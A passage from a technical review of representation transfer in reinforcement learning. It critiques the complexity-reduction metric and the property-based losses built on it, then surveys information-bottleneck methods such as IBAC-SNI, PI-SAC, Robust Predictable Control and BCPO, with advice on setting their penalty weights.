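Miahi also plots the raw score, −L_rep. Transfer improved as L_rep fell towards 0.03, then gradually got worse as L_rep fell further. Miahi attributes the decline to overfitting. The score reflects how easy the training task's value function is to learn, so if learning it becomes too easy, the encoder has fitted to that task's values.

The position of the turning point makes this hard to judge. The lowest L_rep was 0.07 among small ReLU encoders and 0.04 among 640-unit ReLU encoders, while all the FTA encoders were at or below 0.03. The improving part of the curve therefore consists of ReLU encoders and the declining part of FTA encoders, so the curve just joins the two patterns from the previous section. We can't tell from it whether a ReLU encoder with an L_rep of 0.01 would transfer badly.

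For the same reason, 0.03 is not a suitable threshold for other environments, where the scale of the features and rewards would be different. On the normalised score, the entire decline happens between 0.994 and 1.

The overfitting explanation also fits poorly with the diversity results. The FTA encoders that transferred best were among the least diverse in their group, but encoders fitted to the source task's values should also have low diversity, because they are specialised.

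I think it's more likely that the worse FTA encoders keep the cells too far apart. If each cell's features have little in common with any other cell's, all the distances are large, so the slopes are gentle and diversity is high. A new head then has to learn nearly every cell separately.

The correlations across Miahi's encoders are consistent with this:

| Property | Correlation with complexity reduction |
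| --- | --- |
| Diversity | 0.90 |
| Orthogonality | 0.57 |
| Sparsity | 0.52 |
| Non-interference | 0.03 |
| Dynamics awareness | −0.39 |

Encoders with smooth values tended to have more orthogonal features and to place consecutive states relatively farther apart. These correlations pool all the activations, so they have the same problem as before and are inconclusive. Complexity reduction and diversity also correlate at 0.90, so any link between complexity reduction and transfer could equally be a link between diversity and transfer. Wang and colleagues conclude that monitoring either one should help predict transfer to dissimilar tasks.

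### Explaining individual encoders

Miahi and Wang et al. also used the properties to explain why particular changes to the source training helped or hurt. The graph Laplacian task in this table makes the features of successive states more similar, including those of states several steps apart.

| Change to source training | Features | Transfer | Properties that rose | Properties that fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
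| Add five virtual goals | ReLU | Better | Dynamics awareness, orthogonality | None singled out |
| Add five virtual goals | FTA | Worse | Orthogonality | Dynamics awareness |
| Add the graph Laplacian task | ReLU | Much worse | Dynamics awareness, orthogonality, sparsity | Complexity reduction, diversity |
| Add the graph Laplacian task | FTA | Slightly worse | Orthogonality, sparsity, diversity | Dynamics awareness |
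| Remove the image shifts from ATC | ReLU | Much worse | Dynamics awareness | Orthogonality (to 0), diversity |

Complexity reduction explains the transfer result in only one row, the ReLU encoders with the Laplacian task. Dynamics awareness and orthogonality explain the biggest improvement, which came from the five virtual goals. Dynamics awareness rose in all three ReLU rows, but transfer improved in one and got worse in two.

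With six properties to choose from, at least one will nearly always have changed in a direction that fits the result, so an explanation found afterwards is weak evidence. Stronger evidence would come from measuring two new encoders and recording which should transfer better before running the transfer test.

Wang and colleagues report that the best encoders had medium diversity and orthogonality, while Miahi reports high diversity and low orthogonality from nearly the same experiments. They agree that these encoders had high complexity reduction relative to other encoders with the same activation.

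### Rainbow before and after training

Wang and colleagues repeated the measurements on the much larger Rainbow agent. Training cut its raw L_rep by a factor of 26 to 144, depending on the Atari game. The trained encoders generally transferred and the random ones generally did not, so low L_rep and successful transfer went together in all three games.

This shows that the drop in L_rep is not limited to DQN or to a small maze. It provides little evidence about whether the score can tell a good trained encoder from a bad one, because training changes almost everything about an encoder. Sparsity and orthogonality also rose a lot, and any property that training raises would pass the same test. Testing this properly requires many trained encoders per game, including some that solve the default mode but fail on other modes.

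Part of the drop may also come from training making the features larger. In Atari, diversity rose only slightly, though it had moved closely with complexity reduction in the maze. Larger features could explain a large change in complexity reduction and a small one in diversity, because diversity divides out the scale of both features and values. Reporting the average distance between features next to L_rep would have shown whether the features grew.

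Dynamics awareness behaved differently in the games than it had in the maze. It rose in Freeway and fell sharply in Space Invaders and Breakout, ending at a medium-low level in all three. Wang and colleagues speculate that the difference arises because players in Space Invaders and Breakout destroy objects on the screen, whereas the maze's walls and Freeway's traffic follow the same rules throughout. They conclude that high dynamics awareness may not be necessary for good performance.

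### Two losses built from the properties

A correlation can't show that raising the score improves transfer, so Miahi trained agents to raise it. During source training, the agent minimises

DQN loss + w · property loss

where w sets the strength of the property loss. The loss for complexity reduction and orthogonality, CR+O, is

E[ slope(i, j) ] + β · E[ (φᵢ · φⱼ)² − ‖φᵢ‖² − ‖φⱼ‖² ]

Both averages are over random pairs of states from the agent's stored experience. The first term is L_rep, computed with the largest difference over actions. The second term is smaller when the two states' feature vectors are orthogonal and when they are long, and β sets its weight.

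The loss for dynamics awareness and orthogonality, DA+O, keeps the second term and replaces the first:

E[ ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖² ] + β · E[ (φᵢ · φⱼ)² − ‖φᵢ‖² − ‖φⱼ‖² ]

Here s′ is the state that follows s. The first term pulls the features of consecutive states together. Giving every state the same features would satisfy that term, but the second term prevents this.

DA+O is the graph Laplacian loss restricted to states one step apart. The original loss, which also pairs states more steps apart, produced the worst ReLU encoders in the thesis. Miahi found that pairing states fewer steps apart greatly improved them.

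To choose the strength of the losses, Miahi took the largest β that still let the agent solve the source task, from a list of six values. The selected settings differ enormously between networks. Multiplying w by β gives the effective weight of the orthogonality term:

| Loss | Features | w | β | w × β | Transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DA+O | ReLU, 32 | 1 | 5 | 5 | Much better than without the loss, similar to ATC |
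| DA+O | ReLU, 640 | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | Better than without the loss, but not than scratch |
| DA+O | FTA | 0.0001 | 32 | 0.0032 | Better than without the loss |
| CR+O | ReLU, 32 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | Better than without the loss |
| CR+O | ReLU, 640 | 1 | 5 | 5 | Worse than random features |
| CR+O | FTA | 1 | 5 | 5 | Much worse than without the loss |

(The 32 for FTA is not among the six values that the thesis lists, so it may be a misprint.)

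As designed, CR+O raised the complexity reduction score to its maximum in all three networks, but transfer improved in only one. If a higher score caused better transfer, transfer should have improved in the other two as well.

DA+O helped more widely. It made performance with small ReLU features stable across near and distant goals, which was rare among ReLU encoders. It also raised complexity reduction and diversity for the small ReLU and FTA networks, although it contains no term for either. The best results matched but did not beat the strongest existing baselines.

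Miahi concludes that raising desirable properties improves transfer unless it harms other properties that transfer also needs. The suspected problem with CR+O is that it reduces dynamics awareness, which fell a lot in the 640-unit ReLU and FTA networks. The CR+O loss may also overfit when there are many features.

The conclusion is hard to refute, because any failure can be blamed on harm to some other property. The Atari agents also transferred with medium-low dynamics awareness, so low dynamics awareness doesn't always ruin transfer. The number of features can't be the whole problem either, because FTA also has 640 features and did well with DA+O.

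The settings are a more obvious possible explanation. In the table, the one network that CR+O helped had a loss a thousand times weaker than in the other two, and an orthogonality term 50,000 times weaker.

### Larger features, and a lookup table

CR+O can raise the score without simplifying anything. The agent can lower the average slope by flattening its values, rearranging its features or making the features larger. The DQN loss prevents flattening, because the values have to stay accurate. Nothing prevents the agent from making the features larger, which lowers the slopes and leaves the values unchanged, as in the corridor. The second term also encourages larger features, because it subtracts the squared lengths of the feature vectors.

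The loss must have rearranged the features as well as rescaling them, because orthogonality, sparsity, diversity and dynamics awareness all changed, and rescaling affects none of them. Rescaling alone would also hardly change transfer, except through the effect of feature size on learning speed.

We can work out which arrangement the second term favours. Suppose N states are equally likely and their feature vectors are mutually orthogonal, each of length r. Two random draws pick the same state with probability 1/N, so the average of the second term is

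r⁴/N − 2r²

This is lowest at r² = N, where it equals −N. For the 173 cells of the maze, r is about 13.2. A ReLU network with 640 features can reach this minimum by acting as a lookup table, in which each cell has its own feature that outputs about 13 in that cell and 0 elsewhere.

A lookup table gets an excellent complexity reduction score. Its representations of any two cells are √2 × 13.2, or about 18.6, apart. True values in the maze lie between 0 and 1, so no slope can exceed 1/18.6, or 0.054. With an L_max of 5.06, the score is therefore at least 0.989 for any goal.

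In the four-cell corridor, both terms favor one-hot features, which act as a lookup table, over a single position feature. One-hot features with an output of 2 instead of 1 bring the second term to its minimum of −4, and their L_rep is 0.053. A single position feature can't get the second term below −1 at any scale, and at the scale where it reaches −1, its L_rep is 0.247. But only the position feature lets a head apply what it learns in one cell to the next.

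The features of the 640-unit ReLU network look a lot like one-hot features, which act as a lookup table. Their orthogonality and sparsity were almost 1, their diversity rose, and their dynamics awareness fell sharply. One-hot features have all four characteristics, including a dynamics awareness of about 0. A lookup table also solves the source task easily, so the tuning rule, which is based only on source performance, would not have rejected it. On a new goal, though, the head has to learn the cells almost one by one in 100,000 steps.

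The small ReLU network could not have built such a table, because it has 32 features for 173 cells. ReLU features are never negative, so at its minimum the second term would activate one feature per cell and sort the cells into 32 groups. Cells in the same group would differ only in the value of that feature. With a weight of 0.0001, the term probably never came close to its minimum. It raised orthogonality from about 0 and raised the other properties slightly.

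That may be why CR+O helped there. Five virtual goals, ATC with its image shifts, and DA+O all improved small ReLU encoders, and in each case orthogonality was above 0. The Laplacian task also raised orthogonality but still did badly, so orthogonality above 0 seems to help but not to be enough on its own. The gain from CR+O might have nothing to do with smoother values.

FTA needs a separate explanation because its features can't grow. Each of the 32 numbers normally switches on three bins, and the squares of their outputs add up to about 2.6 wherever the number lies, so the whole vector has a length of about 9.2. The loss can only move cells into different bins or push the numbers out of range.

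The pressure to do so was very strong. Two cells whose numbers all fall in the same bins have a dot product of about 84, so they contribute about 84² − 2 × 84, or 6,900, to the second term. The chosen settings multiply that by 5, while the squared errors in the DQN loss are mostly below 1. Miahi reports that the loss pushed FTA's sparsity to its extreme. Sparsity can rise above the usual 85% only if some numbers reach the outermost bins or leave the range, where the gradient disappears. The FTA encoder may therefore have permanently lost some of its features.

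This account fits the reported properties but is still a reconstruction. Miahi plots five properties of these networks, but not the length of their feature vectors, which would show directly how much of the perfect score came from scale. A plot of the distances between the feature vectors of neighbouring cells would show whether the large ReLU network had become a lookup table.

A better experiment would train each network with the slope term alone, the orthogonality term alone, both, and neither, over the same range of weights. It would also choose the weights by transfer to a few held-out goals instead of source performance. Dividing the slopes by the average feature distance would remove the reward for larger features but would not be enough, because one-hot features also do well on scale-free versions of L_rep.

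Miahi chose which properties to raise after seeing which ones were associated with good transfer in this maze, then tested the losses in the same maze with the same 173 goals. The intervention is therefore not an independent test of the properties.

### Related losses and bounds

Later support for the ingredients of DA+O comes from a different setting. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) trains an encoder to predict its own future features, with a penalty that keeps the features of different states orthogonal. The agent must then handle new rewards without further training. With the prediction horizon fixed at five steps, a penalty weight of 1 worked best, and even a weight of 0.01 gave a statistically significant improvement over none. With four seeds per setting, the test can reach significance only if the two groups' results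 hardly overlap.

Without the penalty, the feature vectors grew more and more alike. The second term of DA+O prevents this collapse. The penalty that helped linear heads in the DS-DQN experiments also works by making the features of different states less alike. In all these cases, the orthogonality term counteracts a tendency of training to make features too similar. CR+O training lacks this tendency because the slope term already pushes states with different values apart.

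There is also a theoretical argument for smoothness in agents that learn a model of their environment and practise on trajectories the model generates. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) bounds the resulting error in the agent's return. The bound is tighter when the features lower the Lipschitz constants of the learned dynamics, reward and policy, provided the learned models' errors stay the same.

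That condition is difficult to meet, as the paper acknowledges, because features that lower the Lipschitz constants might also increase the dynamics model's error. In the simplest example, rescaling the features to be ten times larger cuts the reward model's slope to a tenth, but the same relative error in predicting the next features becomes ten times larger in absolute terms. Complexity reduction counts the lower slope as a gain but has no term for the larger prediction error.

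## Training agents to carry fewer bits

CR+O and related methods reshape the features but don't limit how much of the observation the encoder keeps. With a bit penalty, the agent earns reward as usual during source training but is penalized for every bit of the observation that reaches the head. This encourages it to drop background detail that might change in a later task. The best-known methods date from 2019 to 2021, and later research has mostly focused on which bits an agent should keep.

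### How the charge works

An ordinary network can't pay by the bit, because its features hold nearly all the information in the input whatever it has learned. The designer therefore makes the encoder noisy. For each feature it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the head receives a random draw:

z = μ + σ · ε

Here ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two observations whose means are close together relative to σ are hard for the head to distinguish.

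The designer also chooses a reference distribution r(z), usually normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every feature, which is the same for all observations. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far the distribution of z for one observation departs from r. Its average over observations is the upper bound on I(X;Z) described earlier, so training can minimise

reinforcement learning loss + β · average KL

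where β is the price per nat, a unit of 1.44 bits. For one feature and the usual reference,

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

An encoder that outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every observation pays nothing and gives the head no information.

Suppose there are two equally likely observations and one feature, whose mean is 1 for one observation and −1 for the other, with a σ of 0.5 for both. The penalty for each observation is ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.818 nats, or 1.18 bits. The feature can carry at most 1 bit about which observation occurred, and the true mutual information is about 0.91 bits, so the penalty overstates it by about 30%.

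One update of a DQN agent with this penalty goes as follows:

1. The agent draws a batch of transitions from its stored experience.
2. The encoder computes μ and σ for each observation, and a fresh ε turns them into features.
3. The head computes action values from the features, and the DQN loss compares them with their targets.
4. The formula above gives the charge for each observation directly from μ and σ.
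5. The agent multiplies the average charge by β, adds it to the DQN loss and adjusts the weights of the encoder and head.

Gradients can pass through the random draw because, once ε is fixed, z is an ordinary function of μ and σ. In the example, the KL penalty moves μ towards 0 and σ towards 1. With β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the penalty alone would move μ from 1 to 0.999 and σ from 0.5 to 0.5015. If the DQN loss doesn't counteract this, the feature's distribution drifts to the reference over thousands of steps, and the head can no longer make the distinction that the feature encoded.

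Whether the loss favours separating the two observations depends on how much that improves the value prediction. Suppose they are neighbouring corridor cells with values of 0.9 and 0.81. A head that can't distinguish them does best by predicting 0.855 for both, with a squared error of about 0.002. Separating them reduces the error by at most that much and uses 0.818 nats, so this encoding lowers the total loss only if β is below about 0.0025. If the goal reward were 10 instead of 1, the squared error would be a hundred times larger and the threshold would be about 0.25. A β that works in one game can therefore erase useful features in another.

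By the same reasoning, the main danger for transfer is that the penalty removes distinctions a later task needs as readily as it removes the colour of a repainted maze. Separating the maze cells at (5, 7) and (6, 6) doesn't help on the source task, so any positive penalty weight favours merging them, even though a later goal may need them apart. Which distinctions survive depends on everything the features have to predict during source training, including the targets of any auxiliary task.

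### The first methods

InfoBot (Goyal et al., 2019) penalizes the policy for using information about the goal but not for using information about the state. The agent can walk down a long corridor without checking where the goal is, but at a junction it has to know, so it incurs the penalty there. The method was meant to improve exploration in goal-reaching tasks, since the places where the goal matters are good places to explore from. An InfoBot agent does not compress its observations the way the agents in the previous examples do.

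Noise causes a problem in reinforcement learning that it does not cause in image classification, because the agent collects its training data with a noisy policy. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO weight each recorded action by the ratio between its probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that chose it. Noise in the features adds variation to this ratio that is unrelated to learning. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) proposed keeping the noise where it regularises the network and suppressing it where it harms the gradients, for example during data collection. They argue that a bit penalty suits reinforcement learning because it works with little data, which is all an agent has early in training.

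The combination, often called IBAC-SNI, beat the best earlier results on Coinrun, a platform game that tests agents on levels they have not trained on. Igl's doctoral thesis, *Inductive Biases and Generalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which includes this work, gives results for 30 random seeds on Multiroom, a grid world of connected rooms, but only three on Coinrun, so the evidence for its lead there is weak. Both tests measure zero-shot generalisation, not representation transfer.

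Of these early studies, *Predictive Information Accelerates Learning in RL* (Lee, Guo and colleagues, 2020) is the closest to representation transfer. Its agent, PI-SAC, learns to control simulated bodies from camera images. PI-SAC adds an auxiliary task to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard method that trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their values. The auxiliary task encodes the last three frames and the next three actions as a noisy code, then uses the code to pick out the three frames and rewards that actually followed from among those of other samples. The penalty applies only to I(X;Z|Y), the superfluous bits, which the code Z keeps about the past X but which do not help to predict the future Y.

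On Cheetah Run, where a two-legged body has to run fast, Lee and colleagues varied β from 0 to 1. At the end of training, the superfluous information was about 947 nats with β = 0 and about 0 with β = 1. The best agent used β = 0.01 and kept about 6 nats. Some compression made learning faster and more stable, but too much made it worse.

They then froze the features learned on a source task and trained a new agent on a target task, with five runs per setting:

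| Source | Target | Is the target harder? | Effect of compression on transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cartpole Balance | Cartpole Swingup | Yes | Large gain |
| Walker Stand | Walker Walk | Yes | Large gain |
| Walker Walk | Walker Stand | No | Smaller gain |

Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to walk already takes the agent through most of the states that standing requires, so even uncompressed features cover the easier task. In transfer from standing to walking, the new agent meets states that the encoder rarely saw. Lee and colleagues switched off random image shifts in the Cartpole runs to make the benefit of compression easier to see, so compression would probably help less there in ordinary training.

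Training a complete new PI-SAC agent on the target was still more sample efficient than using the frozen features. The features therefore failed to transfer under the definition of representation transfer used in the maze experiments, and compression only narrowed the gap.

It is also unclear how many bits the frozen features had lost. The noisy code exists only inside the auxiliary task. Lee and colleagues froze the 50 noise-free features one stage earlier, which the actor and critic use. These features could still hold nearly every bit of the image even if the code computed from them holds only a few. The experiment shows that penalizing bits in the code made the features more useful to a new agent, but not that features with fewer bits transfer better.

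Another of their experiments shows how an auxiliary task can make the code keep the wrong bits. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target whose position stays fixed within an episode and changes between episodes. Without random image shifts, the code recorded where the target was and nothing about the arm, because the target's position was enough to tell one sample from another. With the shifts, it recorded both. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021) proves more generally that two commonly used objectives, however well the agent optimises them, can produce features that are insufficient for good control, and that a third objective always produces sufficient ones.

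### Paying only for surprises

IBAC-SNI penalizes the information the agent takes from each observation separately. *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) penalizes the information it takes from the whole sequence. The agent learns a model that predicts the next feature vector from the current one and the action, and this prediction serves as the reference distribution. The penalty then applies only to the part of the new observation that the agent could not have predicted.

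For a feature with a σ of 0.5 and a prediction with the same σ whose mean is off by 0.1, the penalty is 0.1² / (2 × 0.25) = 0.02 nats, compared with 0.818 nats for the fixed reference in the earlier example.

The charge also enters the reward, so it affects what the agent does as well as what it represents:

new reward = reward − λ · (information cost of the next observation)

where λ is the price per bit. An agent trained this way prefers situations that are easy to predict. In a simulated driving task, the compressed agents overtook fewer cars. In a version without overtaking they kept a longer distance, since the number of bits per observation rose when another car was within 15 metres.

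On the Walker task, with a budget of 0.3 bits per observation, the method earned a return of 3,562, compared with 1,978 for a recurrent network with a bit penalty and about 530 for penalties on individual observations. On HalfCheetah, a running task, an agent used 2 of its 50 features at the same budget and 10 at a budget of 10 bits. Agents with fewer bits also coped better when Eysenbach and colleagues dropped observations, made the simulated body heavier or reduced friction.

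They tested reuse with a policy trained to push an object to a goal with a robot arm. A new agent then solved three other tasks by issuing one or two feature vectors as commands, each of which the old policy turned into a sequence of actions. The new agent learned much faster than SAC trained from scratch, though SAC eventually overtook it on the hardest task, which required two commands. The test keeps the old head and discards the encoder, the opposite of representation transfer, so it is stronger evidence of reusable behaviour than of reusable features.

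Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that an agent that stops observing and acts only on its predictions loses at most R_max · √(C/2), where R_max is the largest possible return and C is the information budget for an episode. This bound is uninformative once C exceeds 2 nats, because the loss can't exceed R_max anyway. With a discount of 0.99, a rate of 0.3 bits per observation adds up to about 30 bits, or 21 nats. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful at the budgets they tested, and the experiments with dropped observations are better evidence.

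### Which bits to keep

Clauw, Polani and Catenacci Volpi (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Information Bottlenecks for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, study a policy trained on several tasks and then tested on new ones without further training. They prove that excess information, meaning whatever the features hold that does not help predict the policy, bounds the generalisation error. This result is the reinforcement learning counterpart of Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound, which also counts only superfluous bits.

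They add two diagnostics. The first estimates how transferable a pair of tasks is from how much their action distributions, rewards and dynamics differ, and it needs no encoder. The second compares the action distributions within each region of feature space to check whether an encoder has grouped observations that require different actions. An experimenter could use the first to choose source tasks and the second to reject encoders before running a transfer test.

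Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what trained networks keep when nobody charges them. They compared agents whose actor and critic share an encoder with agents that have two separate encoders, and estimated several kinds of mutual information from distances between neighbouring samples. For PPO on Procgen, separating the encoders changed what the features held as follows:

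| Information in the features about | Separate actor, relative to shared | Separate critic, relative to shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive states | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The actor's encoder discarded much of the information that the critic's encoder captured. Garcin and colleagues explain this with the example of an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The agent needs only one bit to choose an action, which is whether the part is defective. It needs the number of parts still to come to estimate the value, and that number doesn't indicate whether the current part is defective. An encoder that keeps only the information needed for one of these tasks therefore can't support the other well.

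When training penalizes a shared encoder for the bits it carries, the features that need the fewest bits depend on whether the head outputs actions or values. The maze agents in this report output action values, so their encoders need information about both for the source goal.

They also prove that the gap between average return on the training levels and on all levels is at most

√( 2D² · I(Z_A; L) / |L| )

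where Z_A stands for the actor's features, L for the identity of the training level, |L| for the number of training levels, and D/2 for the largest absolute value of any state. If values lie between −1 and 1 and there are 200 levels, features that identify the level completely (5.3 nats) give a bound of 0.46, and features that hold 1 nat about it give 0.2. The square root weakens the effect of compression: the 20% reduction in the table lowers the bound by about 11%. This guarantee charges only for information about the level, so an encoder could satisfy it while keeping every detail that recurs across levels.

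Two of their results complicate the case for counting bits. Randomly altering the images improved every algorithm's scores on training and test levels but hardly changed any of the four quantities. The 37% rise in the actor's value information came mostly from the data, because the separate critic led the agent to collect observations that contained more information about value. The share of that information the actor extracted did not change significantly. Comparing bits between two agents therefore requires measuring both on the same observations.

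### Hidden conditions and a rising price

Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Observations Meet Actions*, apply the penalty to a hidden condition that stays fixed for an episode, such as the mass of a robot's body. Their method, BCPO, compresses the last ten steps into a noisy code and gives the code, with the current state, to an SAC agent. The encoder minimises

β · I(Z;O) − I(C;Z)

where O is the ten-step history and C the hidden condition.

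They call a code observation sufficient if it keeps everything the history reveals about the condition. The code is weakly control sufficient if some policy using it can match the best return of an agent that knows the condition, and strongly control sufficient if the optimal action values given the code equal those given the true condition. They prove that if the history identifies the condition without error, a code that is observation sufficient and weakly control sufficient is also strongly control sufficient.

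They also state that strong control sufficiency implies observation sufficiency, but the proof omits a case. Suppose an action leads to a room on the left under one condition and a room on the right under another, and both rooms are worth the same. The optimal action values are then the same under both conditions, so a code that ignores the condition has strong control sufficiency but loses a bit that can be inferred from the history. If a later task puts a reward only in the left room, the agent needs that bit. The proof assumes that different dynamics always produce different values, and merging is risky in the maze because that assumption can fail there.

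In the experiments, a factor between 0.75 and 2 scaled the body's mass during training, and the tests drew it from 0.5 to 2.5. In Cartpole the factor also scaled the length of the pole. The returns are averages over five seeds, after 500,000 steps:

| Task | BCPO | Raw ten-step history as input | Best of the six other methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cartpole | 365 | 419 | 384 |
| Hopper | 1,234 | 1,477 | 1,266 |
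| Walker | 1,652 | 1,742 | 1,763 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,129 | 2,178 | 2,832 |
| Ant | 1,965 | 102 | 1,741 |
| Humanoid | 2,106 | 698 | 2,080 |

Gu and colleagues write that BCPO dominates five of the six tasks, but it has the highest return on three here, and its lead on Humanoid is small compared with the variation between runs. Agents given the raw history score higher than BCPO on the three simplest bodies. The raw history adds more than 1,000 inputs on Ant and more than 3,600 on Humanoid, so any encoder that shortens it could help the agent a lot, with or without a penalty on bits.

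Comparing different values of β, the weight on the information penalty, gives cleaner evidence. A low β early in training led to faster learning and a high β late in training led to better final returns, so schedules that raised β over time did better than fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Each curve averages three seeds, and no setting kept β at zero throughout, so the comparison doesn't show how much the penalty contributes, if anything.

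### Refining instead of compressing

Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory behind lossy compression, asks how few bits can describe something within a given error. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, applies it to states and actions together. The method looks for an abstract version of the problem that minimises

bits about the state + λ · bits about the action + β · distortion

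where the distortion between two state-action pairs is the difference in their immediate rewards plus the discounted distance between the states they lead to. A larger β here means less compression.

BCPO starts with detailed features and tightens. Rosas's agent starts with a coarse problem and refines it, following a bound on the error in its values:

value error ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

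The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the coarse problem, and the abstraction error measures how much the coarse problem differs from the real one. If both are 0.001 and γ is 0.99, the bound is 0.2, and solving the coarse problem perfectly would only lower it to 0.1. The agent does better to refine the abstraction at this point, and the rule is to do so once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error.

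Rosas tested the rule on small tabular problems with known rewards and transitions. The table below describes the first abstraction at which the agent played optimally. The effective number of pairs is 2 raised to the number of bits kept.

| Problem | State-action pairs | Effective pairs | Effective share of states | Effective share of actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Rooms (navigation) | 1,664 | 529 | 37% | 86% |
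| Taxi (picking up and dropping off passengers) | 3,006 | 478 | 67% | 24% |
| DoorKey (fetching a key to open a door) | 1,165 | 155 | 37% | 36% |

The split shows where each problem is simple. In Taxi, picking up and dropping off matter only in a few places, so most of the saving comes from actions. In another problem, where the agent keeps a ring of computers running, the share of information needed to reach 99% of the best return fell as the ring grew.

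The opposite schedules suit their settings. Rosas's agent computes each abstraction from a known model, so it can add detail when needed. A BCPO agent has to learn useful features from experience, and a high penalty on bits early in training can prevent that.

Rosas did not test transfer, and the current method would probably transfer poorly to new goals. The distortion includes the reward, so moving the goal changes which pairs are close. An agent would have to recompute the abstraction for each goal, or use a distortion that covers all the expected goals.

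*The Effect of Representational Compression on Flexibility Across Learning* tests the hypothesis that task representations in humans and artificial networks become more compressed with learning, which would help them generalise but make them slower to adapt. The study varies how long learners pretrain on a task before the relevant dimension changes, as when someone who has sorted cards by colour must switch to shape. The hypothesis is consistent with the maze study's precaution of saving each encoder as soon as it solves the source task.

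### Choosing the price

Published coefficients are easy to misread because authors put them on different terms:

| Work | Symbol | Effect of a larger value | How it is set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kamatsuka and Yoshida | β | Keeps more | Free parameter |
| Lee and colleagues | β | Compresses more | Fixed, 0.01 for most runs |
| Eysenbach and colleagues | λ | Compresses more | Adjusted automatically to a budget |
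| Gu and colleagues | β | Compresses more | Raised during training |
| Rosas | β | Keeps more | Raised as the learning error falls |

The simplest way to choose the coefficient on the KL penalty is to try zero and several values spaced by factors of ten, and record the average KL and return for each. If the average KL is the same at 0.0001 as at zero, the penalty was too weak to matter.

A budget is easier to carry from one environment to another, since the right price depends on the scale of the rewards and the right number of bits does not. The experimenter sets the budget C, and the agent adjusts the price after each update:

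λ ← max(0, λ + step size · (average KL − C))

Eysenbach and colleagues adjust λ, the weight on the information penalty, in proportion to the gap between the information the agent uses and its budget. If the budget is 3 nats, the agent currently uses 5 and the step size is 0.01, λ rises by 0.02. Once use drops below 3 nats, λ starts to fall.

In the maze, the number of cells gives a rough estimate of the right budget. Telling all 173 cells apart takes 7.43 bits, or 5.15 nats. An encoder whose true mutual information is lower than that must sometimes confuse cells, and confusing two cells may be harmless for one goal but harmful for another. The KL overstates the mutual information, so the budget should be somewhat higher than 5.15 nats. In an environment where nobody can count the relevant states, the experimenter has to find the budget by testing.

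The penalty on bits should be tuned on a few held-out goals, separate from both the source goal and the final targets. Source performance alone can't reveal that an encoder has merged (5, 7) with (6, 6), because the merge doesn't lower performance on the source task. A penalty chosen on that task will therefore tend to be too high for transfer.

An extreme penalty on the KL is easy to recognise because the KL falls to almost zero for every feature, the head receives noise unrelated to the observation, and the agent gives every state nearly the same value. The complexity reduction score can't be used to detect this collapse, because it is then close to 1, the best possible. In PI-SAC, zero superfluous information is not in itself a sign of collapse, because superfluous information excludes the useful bits.

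The harm from a moderately high bit penalty is harder to spot. The agent may learn slowly at first, because the penalty discourages it from encoding features before it has discovered their use, or it may settle for a cautious policy that needs little information, like the driver that stops overtaking. Eysenbach and colleagues name lower reward on the training task as the main limitation of their method and consider it unavoidable. In transfer, the typical sign would be good performance on the source goal and nearby goals but poor performance on distant ones, as ReLU encoders showed in the maze without any bit penalty.

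### Separating the charge from the noise

A bit penalty adds noise to the network and penalises information, and either effect could improve generalisation. Noise alone acts as a regulariser. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, also adds noise but without penalising information, and Igl and colleagues place it in the same family of techniques. When an agent acts on noisy features, the noise can also make it explore more.

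The KL penalty may have a simpler effect than compression. If the designer fixes σ at 1, the KL for one feature is ½ μ², so training amounts to adding constant noise to the features and applying an ordinary L2 penalty to their means.

With σ fixed at 1, the average penalty is 0.375 nats for a corridor encoder that outputs the value and 37.5 nats for one that outputs ten times the value. Four cells can carry at most 1.39 nats, so most of the second penalty comes from the features' distance from zero. On complexity reduction, the first encoder scores 0 and the second scores 0.9. The bit penalty therefore favors small features while complexity reduction favors large ones, and an agent trained under the penalty can look worse on complexity reduction simply because its features have shrunk.

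Lee and colleagues ran a control at β = 0, which keeps the noise but removes the compression penalty. It doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the penalty, because the runs with and without it probably also differed in how much the noise disturbed the code. The code has 50 features with σ fixed at 1, and the 947 nats at β = 0 correspond to a gap of about six standard deviations per feature between the code computed from the past and the one predicted from the future. The features must have grown large to produce such a gap, and the noise hardly matters in large features.

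Where the designer lets the network learn σ, the same control fails completely, because without a charge the network can shrink σ until the noise disappears. A useful control has to hold the noise at a fixed fraction of the spread of the features. Four kinds of source training would separate the effects:

| Source training | Noise | Charge | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain encoder | None | None | The baseline |
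| Noise only | Fixed fraction of the feature spread | None | Whether noise alone explains the gain |
| Size penalty only | None | ½ β μ² | Whether smaller features alone explain it |
| Full bit penalty | Learned σ | β · KL | Whether charging for bits adds anything |

The experimenter also has to decide what the new head receives after the encoder is frozen. Many implementations drop the noise at test time and pass on the mean μ. But μ can still separate observations that the noise had blurred together, so the head may get back the bits that the agent was penalized for carrying. Training the new head once on μ and once on noisy draws of z would show whether the transfer depends on the compression.

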